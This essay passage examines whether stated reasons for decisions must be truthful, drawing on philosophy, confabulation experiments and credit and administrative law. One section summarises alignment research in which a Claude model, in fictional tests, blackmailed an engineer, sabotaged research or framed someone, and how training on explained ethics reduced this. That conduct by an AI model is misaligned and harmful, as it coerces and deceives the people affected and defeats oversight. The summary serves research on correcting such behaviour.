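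Schauer's point is about what Ruth ought to do after giving her reason, and Peters's is about what she will tend to do. Peters's argument needs both points, because the colleague would have no grounds to criticize Ruth if she had not committed herself to anything, and her commitment would not make her predictable if she ignored it.

This is an advantage for Ana. If the officer's letter says that he refused her because of her debts, and she pays them off and reapplies, he will find it awkward to refuse her again because her savings are too low, since she can point to what he wrote.

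But it doesn't make the letter true. Peters acknowledges that a commitment can't change the cause of a past decision, and Omar, who asked why he was rejected, still has the wrong answer. Ruth's consistency may make things worse. If she rejects Lena to keep her word, an unconscious pretext becomes a policy, and Lena loses a job without Omar gaining one. Ruth can also reinterpret her reason by explaining that she meant three years in a large firm, or she might find Lena's two years more impressive than Omar's. The original cause would then still influence her decisions alongside the stated one.

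Peters thinks people generally succeed in keeping to their reasons, because otherwise we would hear far more complaints about inconsistency. That is plausible among colleagues who see one another's decisions, but less so for outsiders. Omar, for example, never sees Lena's application, so he can't complain about any inconsistency. Peters expects the effect to be strongest where others check decisions, as in medicine and the courts.

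Peters adds that a hidden process can have a reasonable origin. A doctor may learn explicit rules as a student, practise until she applies them without thinking, and then forget them. Even she can no longer see what produces her hunch, but it goes back to reasons that her profession has examined. He admits that prejudices become habits in the same way.

### Whether people keep to what they said

The experimental evidence for mindshaping comes mostly from follow-ups to the swapped-photograph experiment. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports that in several earlier studies, people who had accepted a swapped choice as their own became more likely to make that choice later. In one of these, a 2014 study of faces by Taya and others, the change in preferences was gone after a week.

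Strandberg and colleagues looked for a longer-lasting effect in politics. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, people marked how far they agreed with 12 statements, such as that the Swedish state should take schools back from local authorities. Their tablet secretly moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale. An experimenter then went over four answers with them, including those two. Half of the participants only had to read out each answer and say what it meant, while the other half also had to explain why they held that view. Participants corrected about half of the altered answers. All participants rated the statements again a few minutes later and after about a week.

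The table shows how far people moved, on a 100-point scale, towards the false answers they had failed to correct. Each figure is a sum of estimates that Strandberg and colleagues obtained by combining the two experiments.

| What participants did | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Read out the answer | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| Read it out and argued for it | 30.3 | 20.2 |

After a week, 41% of the uncorrected answers in the first experiment and 47% in the second were still on the opposite side from the person's original answer. For answers the tablet had not changed, the figures were 12% and 17%.

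So people often come to hold a view they have mistakenly defended, but it is less certain that arguing for the view adds to this effect. Participants who had to argue corrected more of the altered answers (53% against 44% in the first experiment, and 56% against 46% in the second), so those who still missed the changes may have had weaker opinions to begin with. Across all the altered answers, corrected or not, arguing made no statistically reliable difference. People who argued longer for a false answer also did not move further towards it.

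These results also don't establish Peters's claim. The participants kept their *position*, but nobody tested whether someone who had defended state schools on grounds of equality then gave equality more weight in other questions. The experiments suggest that Ruth will go on thinking Omar was unsuitable, but we can't tell from them whether she will reject Lena, as she would if her reason governed her later decisions.

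### Language models that reason first

Peters was writing about pairs of programs in which one decides and the other explains. A reasoning model does both, and because it reasons before it answers, its stated reason can influence the decision, which neither Ruth's afterthought about Omar nor LIME's output could do. As the experiments with hints showed, such reasoning may still omit something that changed the answer.

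Whether a stated reason affects the model's next decision depends on how the firm uses the model. Suppose the model writes that the job needs three years' experience and rejects Omar. If Lena's application comes up in the same conversation, that sentence is still in the text the model works from, and it may well count against her. If the firm assesses her in a new conversation, the sentence is no longer in that text, and writing it did not change the model's weights. The model could then hire Lena without having to explain why it treated her differently from Omar.

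The firm could change this by giving the model a file of its earlier decisions and reasons, with instructions to follow them or explain why a new case is different. Courts treat precedents similarly. The firm could test whether the file worked by assessing Lena's application with and without the entry about Omar. Peters's contrast therefore holds for a separate explanation program whose output goes only to the applicant, but not for every use of a language model.

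### Training on reasons

Training a model on stated reasons can also affect its later behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes fictional tests in which Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, could achieve a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model took the unethical option in 22% of cases on average.

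The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced the rate only to 15%. They then produced new responses in which the assistant again behaved well but more often discussed its ethics and values. Training on the best set of these cut the rate to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much of this material cut it to about 1%.

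Training a model on a much smaller set of conversations worked equally well. In these, the *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, so the model never saw an AI system resisting temptation. This model also did better on a broader test of its behaviour than the models trained on the scenarios. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

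Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean the explanation a user would read, because they had switched off the model's separate thinking text. The better responses may have differed from the others in more than their reasons, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work. Still, the results are evidence against a sharp contrast between experts who have absorbed good reasons and programs that only find correlations. Training on explanations changed the model's behavior in situations quite unlike the ones explained, and medical schools hope for roughly the same effect on their students.

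These experiments don't show that the model bound itself. Ruth gives a reason for her decision about Omar, and giving it affects how she treats Lena. In the experiments, the researchers chose the explanations and trained the model on them. A model shows a commitment of its own, in Peters's sense, only if giving a reason in one case leads it to apply that reason in later ones. Kutasov and colleagues did not test this. They found that models trained on documents about the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so learning to describe a set of values is not the same as adopting them.

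The developer's commitment is easier to identify. *Claude's new constitution* says the document explains the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and "the reasons why", and is the final authority on how the company wants Claude to behave. Anthropic lists honesty among those values. If a Claude model deceives a customer, people can hold this statement against the company, much as Ruth's colleague holds her remark about Omar against her. The company can also retrain the model. Neither response requires knowing whether the model is committed to anything.

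Ana's bank can also commit itself, even if its scoring program can't. It could promise that anyone it refuses for a stated reason will get the loan once that reason no longer applies, provided nothing else has got worse, and overrule the program where necessary. Under such a promise, even the false letter about Ana's new job would help her, because the bank would have to lend to her after two years. But she would have waited far longer than she needed to and still wouldn't know about the postcode penalty.

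## What a person needs in order to contest a decision

If Ana thinks this refusal was wrong, she may want to dispute it before the bank's complaints department, a regulator or a court. A promise about her next application doesn't help her with that. The information she needs depends on what she wants to object to.

### Three objections

Ana could object that the bank has its facts wrong, because her file still lists a loan she has paid off. She could accept the facts but object that they are a bad reason to refuse her, either because a bank shouldn't refuse people for where they live or because her debts are small for her income. Or she could object that the reason given in the letter was not the real one.

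To make the first objection, Ana needs to know what the bank believed about her. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, points out that people who want to correct data only need to see it, but people who accept the data and dispute the reasoning need to know what the reasoning was. Suppose the bank writes that Ana owes 10,000 euros, that it refuses anyone who owes more than a tenth of their income, and that such customers miss more payments. She can dispute the debt with a bank statement, or argue that the one-tenth limit is too strict, without knowing anything about the officer's brain or the program's code.

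The letter doesn't help with the third objection, because a false letter can look exactly like a true one. Ana needs evidence of what produced the refusal. She might compare her application with Ben's, find a message in which the officer mentions her neighbourhood, or persuade a regulator to resubmit her application with a different address.

Even for the first two objections, a stated reason is of little use if nobody holds the bank to it. If Ana proves that she paid off the loan, the officer can correct the file and refuse her again on some other ground. Stated reasons are enough only where the decision-maker has to reconsider the decision in light of a successful objection.

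### Vredenburgh's right to an explanation

In Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, the police arrest Josef K. without telling him why. He never learns the charge, so he can't show that he is innocent or obey rules that nobody will tell him. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) compares him to schoolteachers in Washington, D.C. In 2009 the city introduced a complicated, proprietary model to identify poor teachers, and then fired some teachers partly because of its results. Nobody could explain the firings to them. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it couldn't explain.

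Vredenburgh thinks these people lack what she calls informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to express their wants and values to those who make the rules, to plan their own conduct to meet the rules, and to hold deciders to account for mistakes and unfairness. These abilities matter most in institutions that give some people authority over others and that nobody can realistically avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and, in many societies, banks.

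She follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating a right as a limit on what deciders may do. To establish one, she has to show that it protects an important interest from a real threat, that nothing else would protect that interest equally well, and that nobody could reasonably reject the burden it imposes. A bank could reasonably reject the burden of documenting every detail of every decision and writing a personal explanation for each applicant, so she asks only for what she calls rule-based explanations.

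An explanation of the rules behind a decision can be normative or causal. A normative explanation states the relevant rules and the main reasons for having them or for applying them to the case. People need this to hold decision-makers to account and to comment on proposed rules. A causal explanation tells people what they would generally have to do to meet the rules, such as what helps borrowers keep up their payments. It describes people in general rather than how one decision came about, so it differs from the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

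Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer the objection that people need only evidence of wrongdoing, which is easier to provide than an explanation. Behm applied for a series of low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. The employers used personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most people in his position don't have a lawyer for a father and would not have known that "red" was worth complaining about. They would need to know why the employer thought the test was relevant to the job before they could see that it might not be.

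Vredenburgh thinks that knowing the rules is often enough, so she does not think deciders usually owe people their motivating reasons. Her example is an Australian program, later known as Robodebt, that looked for people who had claimed too much in benefits. It divided a person's yearly income evenly across the year. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in half a year, then claimed benefits while earning nothing in the other half, would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, which was too much for the benefits they received. Once campaigners publicised the method, people with irregular work could show that their debts were mistaken without learning anything more about their own cases.

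This worked because people heard about the method the government actually used. If it had published a different formula, they would have looked for mistakes in the wrong place. Vredenburgh agrees that explanations must be true to be effective, and says that false ones are useless or harmful. Her right to an explanation is therefore closer to the disclosure view than it first appears, since it requires officials to disclose the rules they apply, though not their motives.

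If the scoring program refused Ana, a true account of its rules would mention the postcode penalty, unless the bank described the rules too generally to include it. If the officer refused her out of dislike, the bank could describe its rules perfectly without revealing his motive. Vredenburgh responds that motives are hard to detect in a single case anyway, so it is better to look for suspicious patterns and then make the decider justify them. She cites American hiring guidance from 1979, which treated a group's success rate as evidence of discrimination if it was less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. If a firm hired 30 of 100 white applicants and 20 of 100 black applicants, the ratio would be two-thirds, and the firm would have to defend its procedure.

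Ana has no way to compile such figures. Vredenburgh therefore adds that people should have free access to experts who see many cases and can notice what they have in common. When Indiana automated its welfare system, applicants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing. Such experts would help with most bad rules and many errors, but not if the officer had acted on his dislike only once.

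### Objections to the right

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that explanations would be valuable but doubts they are always available. If a program is very complicated, nobody may be able to say which factors made the difference. People may also want to know why a factor counts. A bank could use an applicant's loan history because it shows how responsibly she handles credit, or only because people with long loan histories tend to be rich. The second reason is less fair, but a program has no reasons for using loan history. Taylor also thinks explaining all this would require far more openness than anyone ever demanded of bank managers. She proposes judging programs by their outcomes, for example by whether they consistently favour the rich.

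The question about loan history is a good one, but Ana can put it to the people who chose to use the program. If they don't know why the program uses a factor, that is itself a ground for complaint. Judging outcomes would help a regulator more than it would help Ana, because one wrong entry in a file makes no visible difference to the statistics for 10,000 applicants.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that cases in which only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision are too rare and scattered to support anything as weighty as a right. They have a point about mistakes of fact, which Ana could find in her file. But she can't object to the postcode penalty until somebody tells her about it, and everyone in a listed postcode is in the same position.

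Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, object that explanations must be true and checkable to be useful for self-advocacy, and that this requirement can make decisions worse. When nobody can set the criteria in advance, a decision-maker who may use only what she can state and prove will ignore some of what she has noticed. A theatre director casting a play is probably in this position. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy alone can't support a general right to explanation, though legality, fairness or trust may require a full explanation in particular cases. Their argument has less force in the case of Ana's bank, because the bank has already reduced its criteria to a formula.

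### Explaining an output and justifying a decision

In *Qualification and Quantification in Machine Learning*, the legal scholar Hildebrandt (2023) argues that computer scientists and lawyers mean different things by "explanation". Computer scientists want to know what led a system to its output, while lawyers want to know whether the decision is justified by reasons that legal rules recognise.

Hildebrandt imagines standing trial for murder. The judge convicts her and explains that his wife has left him, his breakfast was bad and he is tired of listening to defendants. This explanation may be true, but it doesn't justify the verdict, and a court of appeal would overturn it unless there were valid legal reasons for convicting her. Describing how a program reached its output wouldn't justify a decision either. She therefore thinks it misses the point to defend opaque programs by citing the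 hidden motives of human judges, since those motives never justified the judgment.

The example shows that a cause can't replace a justification, but it doesn't show that the cause is irrelevant once a justification is given. Suppose the same judge writes a flawless judgment but doesn't disclose that his breakfast affected the verdict. In a murder trial, an appeal court can at least check whether the evidence supports the verdict. A loan application usually has no single right answer, so it matters more whether the decision was actually based on Ana's debts.

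Hildebrandt leaves room for using a causal explanation as evidence in a dispute about whether a decision was justified. Defendants can challenge a judge who appears biased, and she thinks explanations should help people challenge a biased program in the same way. Someone who sues an insurer normally has to prove their case, which is difficult if the insurer has all the information. European data protection law requires the insurer to show that it had a legal basis for using their data and to explain fully automated decisions.

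She also points to choices that people make before a program calculates anything. To count the cups in a building, someone must first decide whether an espresso glass is a cup. A bank that wants to predict "risk" must likewise decide what to measure. If it counts one payment made three days late as a failure to pay, Ana may have good grounds to object to that definition, no matter how accurately the program predicts such failures.

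Esposito argues that legal explanations need ambiguity, drawing on Hildebrandt's work on printing. Before printing, a text changed as people copied it and readers' comments became part of it. A printed law stays the same while circumstances vary, so people must interpret it, and anyone can challenge an interpretation. Judges' freedom to interpret the law also helps make them independent of the government. Esposito fears that exact explanations from programs would narrow this freedom.

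Ambiguity in a rule helps people argue that a ground is bad. A rule against "excessive" debts gives Ana more to argue about than a limit of 7,500 euros. But ambiguity about which ground the decider used makes a decision harder to contest. If the bank writes only that her "creditworthiness is insufficient", she may disprove a claim about her debts and then be told that the bank meant her job.

### Holding agencies to their stated grounds

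American courts do not let a government agency change its grounds in this way. The leading case is *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). The managers of a water company had bought shares in it while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering plans to reorganise it. The Commission refused to let them exchange these shares for shares in the new company because, it said, earlier court decisions about the duties of managers forbade the exchange. The Supreme Court found that those decisions did not forbid it. The Commission's lawyers argued that its own experience in regulating companies also supported the refusal, but the Court would judge the order only by the grounds the Commission had relied on when issuing it.

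This rules out one kind of post-hoc explanation, in which lawyers find a better reason once the original one has failed. It also means that the reasons the other side has to answer won't change during the case. But the managers won only a reconsideration. The Commission refused them again, this time citing its experience, and in 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal.

Courts normally accept that an agency's stated ground was its real one. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), businesses that sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards challenged the maximum rates that the Secretary of Agriculture had set for them. A lower court let their lawyers question him at length about how he had studied the evidence and whom he had consulted. The Supreme Court said that the lower court should never have allowed this, because courts should no more probe an official's mental processes than a judge's.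 Later cases allow an exception if challengers make a strong showing of bad faith. Together, *Chenery* and *Morgan* come close to the reasons view, because the agency must state its grounds and others may attack them, but courts ordinarily don't examine how the official actually reached the decision.

*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) shows a limit to this. Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. He said the Department of Justice had requested the question because it needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. A majority of the Supreme Court thought the evidence before Ross could support his choice, so he would have won if his stated reason had only needed to be good enough.

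But the record showed that Ross had begun working on a citizenship question soon after taking office, long before the Department of Justice asked for one. His staff had looked for another department to make the request, and the Department of Justice did so only after Ross's department approached it. The Court found, by five votes to four, that the stated reason seemed to have been "contrived" and sent the matter back. The government then dropped the question.

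Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that agencies must give reasons so that courts and the public can examine the real grounds for important decisions, and that accepting invented reasons would defeat this purpose. Ross didn't have to disclose everything, since an official may have unstated reasons, including political ones, as long as the stated reason is genuine. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before set aside an agency's decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He feared that opponents of any policy would now look for evidence of hidden motives. This practical worry is fair and explains why courts ask for strong evidence first, but it doesn't show that an invented reason is as good as a real one. In this case, emails and dates gave the judges enough evidence that they didn't have to guess what anyone was thinking.

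### Pretexts

In discrimination cases, American courts ask about the real reason as a matter of course. The standard procedure comes from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). Percy Green, a black mechanic whom the company had laid off, protested against its treatment of black workers by helping to block the roads to its factory. When he applied to return, the company refused and cited the protest. The Supreme Court set out three steps:

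1. The applicant shows that he was qualified and was rejected in circumstances that suggest discrimination.
2. The employer states a lawful reason for rejecting him.
3. The applicant gets a chance to show that this reason is a pretext.

The Court accepted that the protest was a lawful reason for not hiring Green, but said he could still win by showing, for example, that the company had kept or rehired white workers who had done comparable things. The company's reason could therefore be true, relevant and good enough, and still fail because it was not why the company rejected him.

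Disproving the stated reason for a decision doesn't always reveal the real one. Melvin Hicks, a black supervisor at a halfway house, was fired for supposed rule violations. The trial judge didn't believe those were the real reasons, but thought Hicks's superior might have had a personal grudge against him that was unrelated to race. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Supreme Court held that disproving the employer's reasons did not automatically entitle Hicks to win. A false reason is evidence of discrimination, but employers also lie to hide other motives.

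American employment law also distinguishes a reason someone acted on from a factor that made the difference. Under a 1991 amendment to the Civil Rights Act, an employer breaks the law if race was a motivating factor in a decision, even if other factors also played a part. If the employer can show that he would have made the same decision anyway, the court can still declare that he broke the law, but it can't award damages or order him to hire the person. If Ana's officer hired staff for a bank and rejected her because of her race, but would have rejected her anyway for lack of experience, she could win her case without getting the job.

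### American credit notices

Vredenburgh suggests that a single refusal of credit matters more than a single employer's refusal of a job. American lenders have to give reasons for refusing credit even when nobody suspects discrimination. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must either tell a rejected applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she may ask for them. The lender can't merely say that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the required score. It therefore can't just tell her, "Our rules require a score of 50, and yours is 45", which Tilly would class as a code.

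According to the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender "actually considered or scored". If a person made the decision, the reasons must relate to what that person reviewed in the applicant's record. A lender that uses a scoring system must not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant won't see how it relates to credit. The regulation provides a form with common reasons, but a lender must not tick the closest one if it didn't use that factor.

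The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence", for example, without saying that she hasn't lived at her address long enough. If Ana's bank were American, it could write "address" without mentioning the 15 points or the list of postcodes. Even that word would be much more useful to her than a letter about her debts, because she could ask what is wrong with her address.

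The commentary lets lenders choose among several ways of finding the principal reasons. Compared with applicants who had only just passed, Ana did worse only on postcode, by 12 points. A lender may also compare her with all applicants. If they earn 85 and owe 3 on average, and one in five lives in a listed postcode, Ana does 14 points worse than average on debt, 12 on postcode and 5 on income. Debt is then the largest factor, but the postcode is so close that the bank could hardly leave it out. The commentary also advises against giving more than four reasons, which would make it harder for a bank to hide the postcode in a long list.

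A principal reason need not be a difference-maker. Suppose another applicant earns 60, owes 12.5 and lives in a listed postcode, so she scores 60 − 25 − 15 = 20. Her debt lowered her score more than her address did, but paying it all off would raise her score only to 45, which is still too low for the loan. The bank could truthfully give her debt as a principal reason, and she might wrongly conclude that paying it off would get her the loan.

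### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human review of the case, can give her own view, and can contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

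Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, since the word "explanation" appears only in the regulation's non-binding introductory remarks. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that it does. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth only 10 euros a month on the basis of an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, although CK's credit score was good. The Court had already held in 2023 that an agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it draws strongly on it.

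The Court said that the "main purpose" of the right is to enable people to contest the decision (quoted in Metikoš and Van Domselaar, 2025, *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*). An organisation must therefore describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used and how. The complexity of the operations doesn't excuse it from doing this.

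The Court said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't understand either. It agrees with Esposito that showing the mechanism is not the same as explaining the decision, but its objection is to what people can't follow. The three-part sum that Ana's bank uses is also a formula, but one she can follow, and it may be the best explanation she could get.

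The Court suggested that an organisation might instead tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and on its own it would let the bank mention only Ana's debt. The bank's duty to make clear which data it used should prevent this, because it also used her address.

Companies can no longer refuse to explain a decision solely by claiming, as they often do, that the explanation would reveal trade secrets. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), an organisation that thinks the information contains a trade secret must give the disputed information to an authority or a court, which will balance the interests on both sides. A judge may therefore see the scoring model while CK sees only the part she needs. An Austrian law that generally denied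 people access whenever trade secrets were at risk was incompatible with the GDPR.

The right to human review protects people less if the reviewer trusts the program too much. Buijsman describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters judged 44 applicants with a program's help. Recruiters whose program was right 85% of the time did worse than those whose program was right 75% of the time, because they made less effort. The usual explanations have mostly failed to help people decide when to trust a program, but in a few studies, explanations that made a specific answer easier to check reduced excessive trust. An officer who reviews Ana's score therefore needs a good explanation as much as Ana does.

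### The AI Act

If a person at Ana's bank makes the final decision and gives the program's score only limited weight, the GDPR's right may not apply. Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act covers many such cases. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a "high-risk" AI system, and the decision significantly affects someone who thinks it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. She may then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

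The organisation that used the system, not the company that built it, owes her this explanation. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Article 86 doesn't apply to systems for running critical infrastructure, or where other EU law already provides the same right.

It is not entirely clear when people can start using this right. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports that amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026. They postponed the main duties for systems such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change. Article 86 is outside the chapter containing the postponed duties, so on the face of it Ana can already rely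 on it. Her bank could reply that a right about high-risk systems makes little sense before the rules for those systems apply. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to set out when fully automated decisions are allowed.

The table shows what each of these rules requires.

| Rule | Reasons | Difference-makers | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chenery* and *Morgan* | The agency's own grounds at the time | Not required | Not required |
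| The census case | A ground that really played a part | Not required | Not required |
| American employment discrimination law | A lawful reason that is not a pretext | Affect what the applicant can win | Not required |
| Regulation B | The main factors actually considered or scored | Not required as such | Not required |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The principles actually applied and the data used | One acceptable way to explain | At most for an authority or court |
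| AI Act, Article 86 | The main elements of the decision | Unclear | Only the system's role |

### Who can check the reason

Metikoš and Van Domselaar think European legislation leaves largely open whether an explanation must be faithful or only plausible. The Court's insistence on the principles *actually* applied suggests that it must be faithful, at least under the GDPR. Metikoš and Van Domselaar also describe a Brazilian system called INACIA, in which a language model sorts legal cases by whether they have a basis in law and then gives reasons. A litigant could argue against those reasons whether or not they produced the result. But if the model had relied on her lawyer's name, she might win every argument about the law in her own case while the model continued to misjudge other people's cases.

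How accurate an explanation people are owed depends partly on the purpose of contesting a decision. If the purpose is to reduce errors at an acceptable cost, as some economists of law think, an approximate explanation may be good enough for a parking fine. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that people with the law on their side are entitled to win even if society as a whole is worse off. On his view, the expense of a better explanation is a much weaker excuse for giving one that leads someone to contest the wrong ground.

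Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* argues that post-hoc explanations are too unreliable to justify overturning unfair decisions, so a right to an explanation is feasible only if the model is readable. That requirement is too strict, because an investigator can find out whether Ana's address mattered by changing it and running the model again, even if nobody can read the model. But Ana can't do this herself. She also sees only her own letter, and Smith (2025) warns in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems* that explaining one refusal may not reveal bias in the data or the influence of the company that sold the system.

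A regulator with access to the model could resubmit a thousand refused applications with only the address changed, and compare the results with the reasons in the bank's letters. The regulator could then tell Ana whether the reasons in her letter were true without disclosing the formula. Nobody can rerun the officer's decisions this way. An investigator can read his messages, as the judges did with the Secretary's emails, and compare his decisions. But if Ana was the only applicant he refused out of dislike, and he wrote nothing down, she probably won't be able to prove it.
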